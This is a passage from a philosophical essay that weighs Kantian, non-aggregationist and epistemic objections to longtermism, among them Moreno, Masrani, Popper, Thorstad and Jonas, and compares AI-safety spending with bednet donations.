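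Critics have published versions of this objection against longtermism, usually drawing on the American philosopher John Rawls, who complained that utilitarians don't take the separateness of persons seriously. *Philosophy Against the Present* cites Rawls for the related worry that simple addition works against minorities. Fritz also writes there that people become "a container of value", but in that passage he is following Bernard Williams, who objected that a utilitarian has to drop her own projects whenever the sum comes out against them. The hospital case raises a different problem, which concerns what happens to the patient rather than what is demanded of the person who acts.

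The Spanish philosopher Adela Cortina (2022) uses Kant's vocabulary in *Los desafíos éticos del transhumanismo*. She describes people as beings with dignity and not a mere price, who become persons by recognising one another as valid partners in dialogue. She is criticising transhumanism, so using her words against expected-value calculations extends her argument beyond its original subject.

Julian Nida-Rümelin, a Munich philosopher now better known for denying that machines think, objects to P3 on different grounds. He argues that rights, promises and a person's own commitments give reasons for acting that don't reduce to the value of outcomes. He keeps much of the mathematics of decision theory, but for him a utility function represents what a person coherently prefers, for whatever reasons, and needn't measure the amount of good in the world. He wrote his habilitation, the thesis that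 qualifies German academics for a professorship, on consequentialism, the view that only the value of outcomes makes acts right. *Schriftenverzeichnis Prof. Dr. Dr. h. c. Julian Nida-Rümelin* (Nida-Rümelin, 2025), his list of publications, dates the thesis to 1989, 28 years before MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism".

That distinction is useful against longtermism, though he drew it for other purposes. Arguments for maximising expected utility usually rest on the idea that someone whose preferences break certain rules of coherence will sometimes choose against her own interests. They don't show that a person's utility has to rise with the number of lives. Someone can follow every rule of coherence and still refuse to kill one person for the sake of a trillion.

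The container objection has trouble with rescues. If a boat can reach either a rock with five people or a rock with one, nearly everyone thinks it should go to the five. But if no person has an equivalent, it isn't obvious why. Some philosophers close to Kant, including T. M. Scanlon, argue for saving the five without adding up lives. They say the lone person's claim balances the claim of one of the five, and if the rescuer then tossed a coin, the presence of the other four would make no difference to the decision. On this account, numbers do count when claims are equally strong. A longtermist can then reply that 10¹⁶ future people have claims as strong as ours, which nearly restores the original argument. To resist it, the Kantian has to show that future people have only weak claims or none.

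### Moreno's test of longtermism without addition

Marina Moreno, then a doctoral student in Munich, considered the possibility that the claims are weak. Her article "Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?" appeared in the Intergenerational Justice Review's special issue *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022), and is the most careful European text on this question. She draws more on John Taurek, Weyma Lübbe and Adriano Mannino than on Kant, but her starting premise, that outcomes are better or worse only from some person's perspective, is close to the container objection.

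Taurek imagined six people who will die without a drug. Five of them each need a fifth of the supply, and the sixth, David, needs all of it. Saving the five is better for each of them and worse for David. Taurek asks for whom it would be better that *more* people survive, and finds nobody. Lübbe concludes that the fair solution is a fifty-fifty lottery between David and the group, since that gives all six the highest equal chance of survival. Some medical rules also don't favor saving more people. Moreno points out that Eurotransplant gives patients who need several organs the same chance as patients who need one, and that Germany's 2022 triage law doesn't put two patients who each need a ventilator for one week ahead of one patient who needs it for two weeks.

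Ten thousand fatal car accidents seem worse than one. Moreno admits that this intuition is a great challenge to her view, and she tries to accommodate as much of it as she can. On her view, saving both the five and David is better than saving the five alone, because it is better for David and worse for no one. Claims also differ in strength, so David's life comes before five broken hands. And people who don't yet know which group they will be in can agree in advance to save the larger one, because that raises each person's own chance of survival. She adds that such an agreement doesn't work across generations, because people alive today already know that they would be on the losing side.

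Moreno's next step initially favours the longtermists. Someone who doesn't add up people's claims should look for the strongest individual claim, and she measures strength by the size of the benefit and by how badly off the person is. Since most people who will ever live will probably live in the future, the worst-off person of all time probably will too.

The result changes when she takes the chance of success into account. If you can either lower A's risk of death by 0.00001 or certainly save B from becoming paraplegic, you should help B, although death is worse. Most far-future people are in A's position, because anything we do now is very unlikely to help them. Their large number could make up for this only if their chances were independent of one another, and Moreno explains why with two cases:

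- A thousand people are on a ship, and you can lower the probability that it sinks by 0.001.
- A thousand people have a deadly disease, and you can lower each one's risk of dying from it by 0.001, independently of the others.

The expected number of lives saved is one in both cases. On the ship, you save everybody or nobody, and your chance of saving anybody is 0.001. With the disease, your chance of saving at least one person is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63. Moreno thinks this higher chance is a reason to help the sick. Extinction and misaligned AI resemble the ship, since they affect all later generations together. She tentatively concludes that without aggregation the argument favours the near and medium term over the far future, but she still allows for work against extinction wherever the chance of success is high enough.

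Her use of the disease case is open to question. If outcomes are better only from somebody's perspective, it is hard to see why one patient's claim grows stronger because others nearby have independent chances. Taurek could ask for whom it is better that at least one person survives. Her conclusion holds without this use of the case, though, because the comparison of individual chances already favours the present.

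Greaves and MacAskill's own figures can illustrate the argument. Suppose the $4,000 it costs to save one life with bednets protects a thousand people and lowers each one's risk of dying by one in a thousand. By their estimates, spending the same $4,000 on AI safety would lower everyone's risk by four in a hundred billion. Each bednet user's claim is then 25 million times as strong as anyone's claim to the AI spending, and this ratio is the same whether the future holds 10¹⁴ people or 10²⁴.

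The gap narrows with a larger budget. A billion dollars buys nets for more people but doesn't do more for each of them, whereas in AI safety every extra dollar lowers the same risk further. With a billion dollars and a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, each bednet user has a one in a thousand chance of being saved by the nets, while everybody has a one in 100,000 chance of being saved by the AI safety work. With the 5% risk from the survey of AI researchers, the chance from AI safety rises to one in two thousand. The nets would still be far more likely to save somebody, but a government with billions to spend might reasonably weigh the two causes differently from a donor with a hundred dollars, and Moreno's view allows for this.

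Greaves and MacAskill had tried to answer arguments of this kind in advance. They say that special norms plainly apply when millions of lives are at stake, and that anyone who explains why will end up supporting their conclusion. Moreno cites Karri Heikkinen's reply, which she finds convincing, that one can agree the larger catastrophe is the worse outcome and still deny that this determines which one we have a duty to prevent.

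### People who may never exist

Moreno allows that far-future people have claims, only weak ones. A Kantian can also argue that some of them have no claims at all.

- People have duties to persons who exist or will exist.
- Someone who never exists is nobody, and so has no claim to come into existence.
- So if extinction prevents 10¹⁶ lives, it doesn't wrong the people who would have lived them.

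On this argument, a couple who decide not to have a child wrong nobody, but a company that buries toxic waste in containers that will leak in 2200 wrongs the people who drink the water then, even though none of them exist yet. Both verdicts seem right. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant writes that parents bring a person into the world without asking and must therefore make the child as content with its condition as they can. That duty begins with the child, and Kant mentions no duty to children a couple doesn't have.

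The Kantian accepts P1's claim that distance in time makes no difference, since a person born in 2200 has the same dignity as a person born in 1990. But the Kantian rejects its other claim, that helping someone and creating someone matter equally.

Other European and Spanish-language authors discuss related positions that a Kantian shouldn't adopt. In his review of Ord's *The Precipice* for the Intergenerational Justice Review, Tolga Soydan says that the people suffering now are real, "in contrast to the non-existent humans of the future". Taken literally, this would also excuse the company with the leaking containers. *La relevancia del debate presentismo/eternismo en ética* (2025) examines how presentism, the related metaphysical view that only present things exist, bears on arguments against considering future individuals. The Kantian argument doesn't need presentism, because it depends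 on whether somebody *will* exist. Terán (2025) describes a view on which all future individuals count for less than present ones, but no less in a thousand years than in a hundred. Such a discount treats dignity as something that comes in amounts. Cortina's account also has a difficulty, because if we become persons by recognising one another, it needs an explanation of how people in 2200 qualify when they can't recognise us back.

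A longtermist may object that if merely possible people have no claims, we seem to wrong nobody by creating a child who is certain to live in unbroken agony. The Kantian can answer that this child will have a complaint once we create it, whereas a happy child we never have cannot complain. The answer is coherent, but it commits the Kantian to saying that the joy of a flourishing civilisation in the year 10,000 gives no one a duty *to its members* to ensure they exist. Some Kantians will want humanity to continue for reasons that don't involve owing anything to anybody, and the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas based an imperative on such a reason.

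The argument also does not apply to every longtermist case. In Greaves and MacAskill's scenario of a permanent dictatorship, billions of people will exist and suffer under it, so by the Kantian's own standard they have claims on us, however small our chance of helping them.

### Using present people for a future total

- Nobody may make people serve an end through treatment that they could not agree to.
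- Someone who kills or gravely harms people now, in order to raise the number of future lives, makes them serve an end in this way.
- So nobody may do it, however large the number.

Suppose a state forcibly infected prisoners to test a vaccine against an engineered pandemic. If the vaccine lowered the risk of extinction even slightly, the prisoners' deaths would be negligible by Bostrom's figures. A Kantian would forbid the experiment whatever the figures. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in 2006, when it struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The judges held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects, even if they would probably have died soon anyway.

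Christopher Coenen and Reinhard Heil, who study technology and its social effects in Karlsruhe, published the best-known German version of the mere-means charge in 2014. They say that transhumanists misunderstand their own Enlightenment heritage. *Philosophy Against the Present* summarizes their argument: Enlightenment thinkers wanted a self-critical ethics for autonomous people, whereas transhumanists use the human being as a mere means to subjugating nature, which makes humanity an appendage of its technology. Heil and Coenen also trace the history of transhumanist hopes from eugenics to human enhancement in *Zukünfte menschlicher Natur*.

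Their 2014 charge was aimed at transhumanism, and Fritz extends it to longtermists. It fits Bostrom's hopes for a posthuman future, but not Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, which includes only biological humans. It is also somewhat unclear whom transhumanists are supposed to be using, because "the human" in general can't refuse consent the way the prisoners in the vaccine trial can. Fritz takes a more direct version of the objection from Karl Popper, the Vienna-born philosopher, who argued against making one generation's suffering a means to the happiness of a later one. Popper was writing about utopian politics, but his objection applies unchanged to longtermism.

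Longtermists actually recommend a different kind of act, such as giving $100 to AI safety instead of to bednets. A child in Malawi may die who would otherwise have lived. But the donor hasn't *used* the child, who plays no part in the plan, and the plan would work just as well if the child lived in a country without malaria. The mere-means rule therefore doesn't apply to the donation, and Greaves and MacAskill's argument for non-utilitarians already excludes cases like the vaccine trial.

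Most published criticism that names longtermism is about the neglect of people alive now. In *The Threat of Longtermism*, an article in a Slovak philosophy journal, Hicks and Janus (2023) call it an unethical trade-off to put possible benefits to future generations before the interests of people alive today. The article's keywords include Martha Nussbaum but not Kant. The medical ethicist Pöld, in *Longtermism and Medical Ethics*, lists the possible neglect of present people's rights among the problems others have raised. Neglect can be a serious wrong, but unlike the Kantian objection to adding up lives, this complaint requires the premise that people in poverty have a right to the donor's help.

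Kant comes closer to that premise than many readers would expect. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he remarks that the rich can afford to be generous mostly because governments have unjustly favoured some people over others, and he wonders whether their help deserves to be called charity. If the donor owes part of the $100 to others, she isn't simply free to give it to whichever cause has the highest expected value. This is probably a better starting point for a Kantian argument for bednets than the mere-means rule, which is better suited to the vaccine trial.

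### Kant's generations of builders

Longtermists can also cite Kant. His *Idea for a Universal History with a Cosmopolitan Aim* (1784) is closer to longtermism than Hegel's philosophy, which Müller compared it with. Kant supposes that nature intends human beings to develop their reason fully, which takes far more than one lifetime. Earlier generations then seem to toil only for later ones, like labourers on a house that only the last generation will have the luck to live in. He calls this strange, but unavoidable if individuals die and the species goes on. In a 1793 essay he goes further, claiming that people have a duty to influence posterity so that it keeps improving.

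Kant therefore doesn't support the view that the distant future is none of our business. But the labourers in his 1784 essay don't know that they are building the house. Kant is suggesting a way to find a pattern in history, and he gives nobody permission to force people to work towards it. He also says in the essay that we are not indifferent even to the most distant age of our species, provided we can expect it with certainty, whereas longtermists ask people to act on chances of one in a trillion. In 1797 he writes that if justice perishes, it is no longer worth anything that human beings live on the earth, which is roughly the opposite of Bostrom's order of priorities.

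### A one per cent risk for everyone alive

Kantians who reject the sums in the longtermist argument still have quite a lot to say about dangerous AI. Suppose a developer switches on a system with an illustrative 1% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive, and asks none of them. An expected-value calculation gives 80 million deaths, and a longtermist will add 1% of future lives, which is another hundred trillion on Bostrom's lowest figure. A Kantian can object to the developer's decision without using either number.

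- Every person has a right that nobody else gamble with their life without the authority to do so.
- The developer gambles with the life of every person alive and has no such authority.
- So the developer wrongs every person alive.

A case with one victim instead of eight billion tests this. A man loads one chamber of a hundred-chamber revolver, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. He wrongs her even if the gun doesn't fire, and we can judge this without knowing how many descendants she might have had. The developer does the same thing to her. Doing it to everyone else as well adds victims, but the wrong to her is already complete and doesn't depend on any future person.

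The better basis for the objection is what Kant calls the innate right to freedom, each person's independence from the arbitrary choice of another. The developer violates this right by making a choice that belonged to the sleeping stranger. Strictly speaking, the developer isn't using her merely as a means, because the developer has no use for her.

Drivers also endanger strangers without their consent, but one car journey poses only a minute risk to any particular pedestrian, who also benefits from the public rules that govern driving. The developer's better defence is that the system might cure diseases. Suppose it lowers everyone's risk of early death by two percentage points and raises it by one. Each person then gains on balance, and Moreno's non-aggregationist, who accepts policies that improve everyone's prospects, might well approve. A stricter Kantian would compare the developer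 to a surgeon who operates on a competent patient without asking her, which wrongs her even when the odds are in her favour.

Eight billion people will never consent unanimously to anything, so the stricter view seems to forbid the system permanently. Kant's political philosophy suggests a way out, since he thinks public law can bind people who haven't individually agreed to it. On this view, the developer would need authorisation from institutions entitled to decide for the people at risk. No such institution exists for the whole world, and Kantians don't seem to have a worked-out answer to this.

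Kantians can be stricter about AI than longtermists on one point. If a system carries a 1% risk of killing everyone but would lower other extinction risks by two percentage points, adding up future lives favours switching it on by an astronomical margin. Kantians still object that the developer had no right to decide whether to take that risk.

The argument depends on the size of the risk. It is very strong at one in a hundred, but at one in a trillion the developer imposes less risk on any given stranger than a careful driver does, and the complaint disappears, even though an expected-value calculation can still give a large number. A Kantian who argues this way therefore has to accept a fairly strong version of P4. The conclusion is also a prohibition addressed to the developer and to any government whose job is to protect people's rights, so a donor with $100 can accept the whole argument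 and still spend the money on bednets.

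## Objections to calculating the far future

A utilitarian who accepts adding up lives can object as easily as a Kantian to the numbers longtermists use. The objection is mainly to P2, the claim that there may be astronomically many future people, and P5, the claim that spending now can lower the risk. Both claims depend on estimates of things nobody has observed.

### Measured rates and personal credences

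Economists since Frank Knight have distinguished risk from uncertainty. An insurer who covers a hundred thousand houses faces risk, because she knows roughly how many burn down each year and can set a premium without knowing which ones will. A diplomat who wondered in 1910 whether a war would end the Habsburg monarchy faced uncertainty, because he had no long series of similar monarchies and wars to estimate a rate from. He could still have a *credence*, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly he expected it.

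Like the insurer's figure, the bednet figure rests mostly on observed frequencies, because researchers have compared villages with and without nets many times. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, made a grant of $276 million in 2026 for nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo and expects it to avert about 67,000 deaths. That is about $4,100 per death averted, or 0.024 lives saved per $100, close to what Greaves and MacAskill assumed in 2021. There is no record of outcomes from superintelligent machines, so a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe can only be a credence.

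The machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani (2020) built his attack on longtermism around the difference between measured and guessed probabilities. In engineering, he writes, people measure probabilities, or a robot learns them by bumping into walls. The numbers for AI safety come from no such process, so multiplying them only produces another guess, however precise it looks. Longtermists nevertheless compare the product with GiveWell's estimates as if both were measurements.

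Longtermists reply that a donor has to do something with her $100, and that if she buys nets, she is acting as though the chance of helping through AI safety were below some threshold, even if she refuses to estimate that chance. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2020), in *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism [Technical]*, shares Masrani's worry about utopianism but considers his attack on expected utility mistaken.

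The bednet figure also contains some guesswork. The grant should lead to about 92 million nets, including 46 million that GiveWell thinks nobody else would have distributed. No trial can measure what other donors would have done, but a bad guess about this might change the result by a factor of two or three. The AI credence could be wrong by a factor of a million without anybody finding out. So the critics have a good case for distrusting the result of the AI calculation, but a weaker case for rejecting such calculations altogether.

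A later essay with the same title as Masrani's, *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, makes this case without rejecting credences. It compares the longtermist to an amateur investor who is sure that Indian shares will beat every other market. Her estimates imply that she should put all her money into them, but amateurs who act on such estimates usually do worse than people who diversify. She would therefore maximise her expected wealth by ignoring her calculation. The essay argues that a donor should likewise suspect a mistake when a charity looks billions of times better than its rivals.

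### Wenzlhuemer on effects millennia away

Roland Wenzlhuemer, a historian of globalisation in Munich, studies how connections and interruptions together shape global processes. In his June 2026 essay *Dreaming in millennia*, he argues that longtermists assert a causal link between present acts and people thousands of years away but have no way to check it.

Wenzlhuemer compares longtermists to Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Seldon calculates that the Galactic Empire will fall, and that careful intervention can shorten the dark age afterwards from 30,000 years to 1,000. His plan works because Asimov gives his equations a predictive power that no real science of history has. Wenzlhuemer writes that longtermists need the same power.

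Wenzlhuemer also compares their arithmetic to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying factors such as the share of stars with planets and the share of planets that can support life. Several of these factors are unknown or inferred from a single case, the Earth. In his view, uncertainty about the far future is worse than ordinary ignorance because research cannot reduce it, since there is less information to collect the further ahead we look.

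Longtermists have a good answer to part of this. Greaves and MacAskill rely on "persistent states", conditions that tend to last once the world has entered them. Extinction is the clearest example. If humanity dies out in 2090, we can be completely confident that the human population in the year 12,000 will be zero. An act to prevent that extinction only has to make a difference by 2090, so longtermists need to predict its effects over decades rather than trace a chain of causes across millennia.

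But the argument also requires an estimate of what happens if humanity *survives* 2090, and Seldon's problem applies to that estimate. Survival isn't persistent in the same way, since humanity can survive this century and die out in the next. The Munich objection therefore weakens P2 more than P5, though it doesn't make P5 any easier to establish.

Wenzlhuemer adds that we don't know what people in the distant future will value, and Hicks and Janus make a similar point about what they will need. If we spend billions boring freight tunnels for our descendants, for example, nobody may be moving freight that way a century later. This is a fair objection to building the tunnels, but a weaker one to preventing extinction, because people have to be alive to want anything. Someone who doubts that future lives will be good on balance can still raise it in both cases.

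Longtermists sometimes argue that our ignorance of the future weakens the case for bednets, because saving a child also has ripple effects that are hard to predict. Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* discusses at length a talk in which Greaves worries that these unseen effects outweigh the measured ones and might even be harmful. Greaves tentatively concludes that this favours work against extinction, because the long-run effects of that work are easier to judge. Masrani finds this circular, because she identifies the predictable causes by looking at what longtermists already fund. He is too harsh about extinction itself, since its long-run effect is obvious, but Greaves still needs evidence that a given grant makes extinction less likely.

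### Popper on future knowledge

Fritz took another objection from Masrani, who had it from Popper, so a Viennese philosopher's argument returned to German-speaking critics through an English-language blog. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) Popper argues roughly as follows:

- The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
- We cannot predict by scientific methods how our knowledge will grow.
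- So we cannot predict the future course of human history.

The argument depends mainly on its second step, that we can't predict future discoveries. If we could say today exactly what physicists will discover in 2080, we would already have discovered it. Masrani gives the example of someone in the year 1200, who couldn't have assigned any probability to the invention of the internet in the 1990s because he couldn't have conceived of it.

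Popper said that his argument doesn't rule out predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and that it rules out historical prediction only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome. Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, relied on these limits in his reply. If Popper's argument defeated AI forecasts, he wrote, it would seem to defeat climate forecasts for 2100 too, since they also depend on what people will do and invent. He thought the two differed only in degree.

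Masrani answers that climate scientists rely on laws, while AI forecasters rely on trends. Astronomers can say that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 because laws hold everywhere. Trends stop, so a child who is one foot tall at one and two feet tall at two will not be fifty feet tall at fifty.

This distinction is real, but every climate projection for 2100 combines laws, such as the greenhouse effect, with assumptions about society. How much carbon people will emit in 2070, for example, depends on politics and on technologies that don't exist yet. Daniel's argument seems to me the stronger one, though differences in degree can be very large.

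Popper's argument also counts against confidence that AI is safe. If nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, nobody can know that engineers won't learn how to build a machine that kills people. Masrani gives "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a nonsensical prediction (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly human abilities in all areas). By his own reasoning, the prediction that we will *not* have it is no better founded. Such ignorance can be a reason for precaution, which Hans Jonas made central to his ethics.

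Masrani argues, more radically, that the expected number of future lives is undefined. Infinitely many futures are possible, since someone might shout "1", or "2", or "3", and so on. In an infinite set of black and white balls, the proportion of black ones depends on the order in which we line them up, so he concludes that "the probability" of a black ball means nothing. But infinitely many versions of tomorrow are possible too, and we can still group them into those with rain and those without and give each group a probability. If Masrani's argument worked, the expected benefit of bednets would be undefined along with that of AI safety.

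### Thirteen orders of magnitude

Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is that $100 spent on AI safety saves 10¹² lives. The table shows how many times that figure can be divided by ten before it falls below the 0.024 lives saved by spending $100 on bednets.

| Cut in the AI estimate | Lives per $100 on AI safety | Comparison with bednets |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 trillion | 41 trillion times better |
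| a million | 1 million | 41 million times better |
| a trillion | 1 | 41 times better |
| ten trillion (13 orders) | 0.1 | 4 times better |
| a hundred trillion (14 orders) | 0.01 | bednets 2.4 times better |

If a ten-year study found that AI safety grants were a million times less effective than assumed, AI safety would still rank first. If a second study found that the danger itself was also a million times smaller than people thought, AI safety would still rank first by a factor of 41. By the calculation in *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, it would be worth spending the entire annual output of the United States to lower existential risk by 0.0000000000005%, or one part in 200 trillion.

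Critics see this as proof that evidence has no effect on the argument's conclusion. If neither commission could have changed the answer, there was no point in appointing them. Ben Chugg's *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* therefore calls the view irrefutable. Masrani adds that anyone can use the same reasoning against longtermists by inventing "super x-risks" with still larger stakes, which would then divert money from AI safety.

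The revisions to Greaves and MacAskill's paper give the critics some support. The draft that Masrani attacked in 2020 assumed at least 10¹⁵ future lives, while the main estimate in the 2021 version is 10²⁴, a billion times more. The estimated cost of saving a life with bednets rose only from $3,500 to $4,000. The change in future lives is less damaging than it looks, because 10¹⁵ was a minimum and the 2021 paper also gives lower estimates. Greaves and MacAskill also dropped a much-quoted remark that one can often simply ignore the effects of the first hundred or even thousand years, so critics who still quote it are relying on a superseded draft.

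Longtermists can reply that a conclusion isn't suspect merely because it would survive large errors. The Sun outweighs a bicycle by 29 orders of magnitude, so we could misjudge its mass enormously and still be right that it is heavier. But astronomers can measure the Sun's mass, whereas the longtermist conclusion tolerates large errors almost entirely because of one input, the number of future lives, which nobody can check.

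Longtermists have a better reply in their lower estimates. With 10¹⁸ future lives, the AI figure can fall by seven orders of magnitude before the ranking changes, but with 10¹⁴ it can fall by only three. On the restricted estimate, either of the two commissions alone would have reversed the ranking. Evidence can therefore change the ranking for a longtermist who leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

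Evidence also matters for choices within longtermism. A donor who compares AI safety with work on engineered pandemics multiplies both by the same number of future lives, so the number cancels out. The choice then depends on which danger is bigger and which one money can do more about.

The size of the number also doesn't settle whether the effect is good or bad. If safety research mostly helps companies build dangerous systems sooner, spending $100 on it loses lives on an astronomical scale. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* gives the example of technology for deflecting asteroids, which could also let somebody steer one towards an enemy. A finding that the spending does more harm than good would therefore overturn the ranking, even on the main estimate. Longtermists can cite this to show that their view is responsive to evidence, but they have rather little evidence on this question,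 where they need it most.

### Fanaticism

In fanaticism, a tiny chance of an enormous value outweighs any certain good. The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging, which Hicks and Janus retell from Bostrom. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for your wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. You refuse, so he keeps raising the offer. If you go by expected value and your trust in him doesn't fall as fast as his promises grow, you eventually hand over the wallet. Hicks and Janus think large sacrifices now for a far-off future are foolish in the same way.

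Whether the comparison to Pascal's mugging is fair depends on which probability one means. Longtermist estimates of the danger from AI run from 0.1% to 5% and higher, which isn't tiny. The chance that a particular $100 averts that danger is one in a trillion, but a billion dollars has a one in 100,000 chance, and people fasten their seat belts against smaller risks. So the comparison doesn't fit a government that spends a billion dollars to protect its living citizens.

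The figure of a trillion lives per $100 is based on 10²⁴ expected lives, almost all of them in futures in space or on computers, which a reader may think very improbable. Greaves and MacAskill say their assumption about very small probabilities "may be essential".

Defenders of longtermism argue that refusing to be fanatical also has unwelcome consequences. Suppose you are certain to save a thousand people, and someone offers you a swap that would save ten times as many but lower your chance of success by 1% of its previous value. That seems a good trade, but you then get the same offer again and again. After three thousand swaps, the number of lives has more than three thousand digits, and your chance of saving anybody is below one in ten trillion. To avoid that outcome, you have to refuse one of the swaps, though it's hard to say which one, and so turn down a tenfold gain because of a tiny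 loss of probability.

This shows that everyone has a problem, but not that the fanatic's is the smallest. A person can reasonably be more confident that the last gamble is crazy than that every step leading to it was fine, and most people probably are.

### Is climate change an existential risk?

German critics had complained that longtermists rank AI above climate change, even though the evidence for climate change is much better. Hicks, of the European Graduate School in Switzerland, and Janus, an independent researcher, focus on this comparison. They start from Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* of the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century: about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. They acknowledge that longtermists take climate change seriously, both as an emergency and as something that could make other catastrophes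 more likely.

One of their complaints concerns the definition. Climate change will probably leave survivors, so longtermists don't count it among the main existential risks. Hicks and Janus object that those who come through will be the people with money or with a state that looks after them. Whoever accepts the definition, they argue, implicitly accepts that the poor will die. (They say this of an "extinction-level" event, which strictly speaking nobody survives, but it fits a collapse.)

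Redefining "existential" would change less than Hicks and Janus hope, because the word appears nowhere in the calculation. If a climate disaster killed a billion people and civilisation recovered within five centuries, the loss would still be only a small part of the 10¹⁴ lives that longtermists expect even on the restricted estimate. To give climate change higher priority, Hicks and Janus would have to argue that a billion deaths matter in a way the total doesn't capture. That would be an objection to P3, and they come close to making it when they appeal to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who asks what each person is able to do and be.

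The other complaint is about evidence. Hicks and Janus write that Ord's estimates have no methodology behind them. If they are right, his low estimate for climate change is also unsupported, and nobody can say which danger is larger. According to *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, most of the risk Ord attaches to climate change comes from the chance that the models are wrong, so this estimate too is a credence rather than a measured rate.

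Climate scientists have excellent evidence that the planet is warming and that this harms people, but much weaker evidence about whether it could end humanity. Hicks and Janus tend not to distinguish these claims. Their examples are hunger, floods and the widening gap between rich and poor countries. They also cite seven million deaths a year from climate-related crises, though the World Health Organization usually gives that figure for air pollution. These harms are a strong reason to act on climate change, but they support the case against ranking causes by extinction risk better than the claim that climate change is an extinction risk.

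The researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, whom Fritz cites, suggest looking for processes that raise the overall likelihood of extinction rather than for a single hazard that kills everyone. They think speculative dangers get too much attention because it is easier to tell a complete story about them. On their approach, climate change could matter a great deal even if it would not kill everyone by itself.

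### Thorstad on risk that never goes away

David Thorstad similarly distrusts the astronomical numbers, but he argues using the longtermists' own methods. "High Risk, Low Reward", a paper of his that Wenzlhuemer cites, starts from the idea that surviving this century is worth less if the next one is just as dangerous.

Suppose humanity faces the same risk every century, AI is the only danger, and each century humanity survives adds ten billion lives. Suppose also that spending a billion dollars removes 1% of this century's risk.

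- If the risk is 10% per century, the money raises the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points. Those who survive can expect ten centuries on average, counting this one. The gain is 0.1% of ten centuries, or a hundredth of a century.
- If the risk is 0.1%, the money raises the chance of survival by only 0.001 percentage points, but survivors can expect a thousand centuries. The gain is again a hundredth of a century.

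A greater danger leaves more risk to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. The billion dollars therefore saves a hundred million expected lives whatever the level of danger, or ten lives per $100. That is still about 400 times better than bednets, but far below 41 trillion. If AI accounts for only 0.1 percentage points of a total risk of 10%, the figure drops to 0.1 lives per $100, four times better than bednets. Bednets would then be the better choice if the claim that a billion dollars removes 1% of the danger were more than four times too high, so the comparison depends on the evidence for P5.

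Longtermists usually answer that the danger is temporary. If humanity gets through the next century or two, they expect the risk to fall permanently to almost nothing, which would make an enormous future likely enough to matter again. Wenzlhuemer reports that Thorstad examines the reasons people give for this, including growing wisdom, economic growth and the settlement of space, and finds none of them convincing. A longtermist can grant that and still put the chance of such a lasting drop at one in a thousand. With 10²⁴ lives at stake, that is enough to bring the expected benefit back up to a billion lives per $100, provided one is willing to base the decision on a small credence in an enormous future.

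## Reasons to prevent extinction that need no expected values

Preventing human extinction might be one of our first duties even if every longtermist estimate of the far future is wrong. Several European philosophers argued for such a duty decades before MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism", most of them with the atomic bomb in mind. Their arguments don't add up future lives, so they don't need P2, on the number of future people, or P3, on adding up value. Two of the best known of these philosophers, Hans Jonas and Günther Anders, had studied with Heidegger and left Germany in 1933, the year the Nazis came to power.

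### Jonas's duty to "the idea of Man"

Jonas begins his main work with the chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human beings, who cross the winter sea, plough the earth and build cities. He chose it because the sea and the earth in the song stay as they were, however hard people work at them. As long as people could not change nature in a lasting way, moral philosophers could concentrate on how people treat their neighbours. In the essay *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas argues that modern technology has changed this, and that its new powers raise questions for which traditional ethics has no precedent.

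In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979), Jonas proposes a new imperative: we should act so that the effects of our actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life on earth. Theis (2019) notes in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung* that readers have mostly concluded from this that we are responsible for the existence of future generations and therefore for preserving nature. But survival alone does not satisfy the imperative, because the life that continues must be "genuine." We would violate it if our use of drugs or genetic engineering left people contented but incapable of moral responsibility.

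Jonas thinks Kant's test, which asks whether a person can consistently will that everyone follow her rule, cannot produce a duty to prevent human extinction. He argues that someone can will the end of humanity without contradicting herself. For example, she might prefer a short burst of self-fulfilment to an endless, mediocre future.

He also agrees with the Kantian that people who never exist have no claims on us. On his account we owe the survival of humanity to "the idea of Man", a being that can take responsibility, and not to the individuals who would live later. Ten thousand people could keep that idea alive as well as ten trillion, so the duty does not depend on the size of the future population.

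It is hard to show that this idea has any authority over us. In Young's summary in *Hans Jonas*, Jonas argues that nature has a "volition" towards conscious life, which is good in itself, so the first principle of ethics is never to put the existence of human life at stake. Jonas also appeals to a newborn baby, whose mere breathing is enough for the adults nearby to see that they ought to look after it. The baby has done nothing for them and can't insist on any rights. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (Philosophy World Democracy, 2021) explains that this kind of responsibility needs neither rights nor reciprocity, but does need people in the future who can bear it.

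Both arguments have gaps. Biologists can explain the eye without supposing that nature has purposes, and even if conscious life were one of nature's purposes, we could ask why it should be ours too. The example of the baby shows that we must care for children who exist, but not that there must always be children. Similarly, people who make promises ought to keep them, but it doesn't follow that there must always be people who make promises. Jonas later conceded that he could give rational support for a choice but no proof, and hoped that a future metaphysics would do better. The Frankfurt philosopher Karl-Otto Apel objected that we can't separate preserving humanity from making human life freer and more just.

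Jonas's practical rules are easier to accept than his metaphysics. Most people who see no purposes in nature would still say that nobody may gamble with the whole of humanity.

### The ban on wagers and the heuristic of fear

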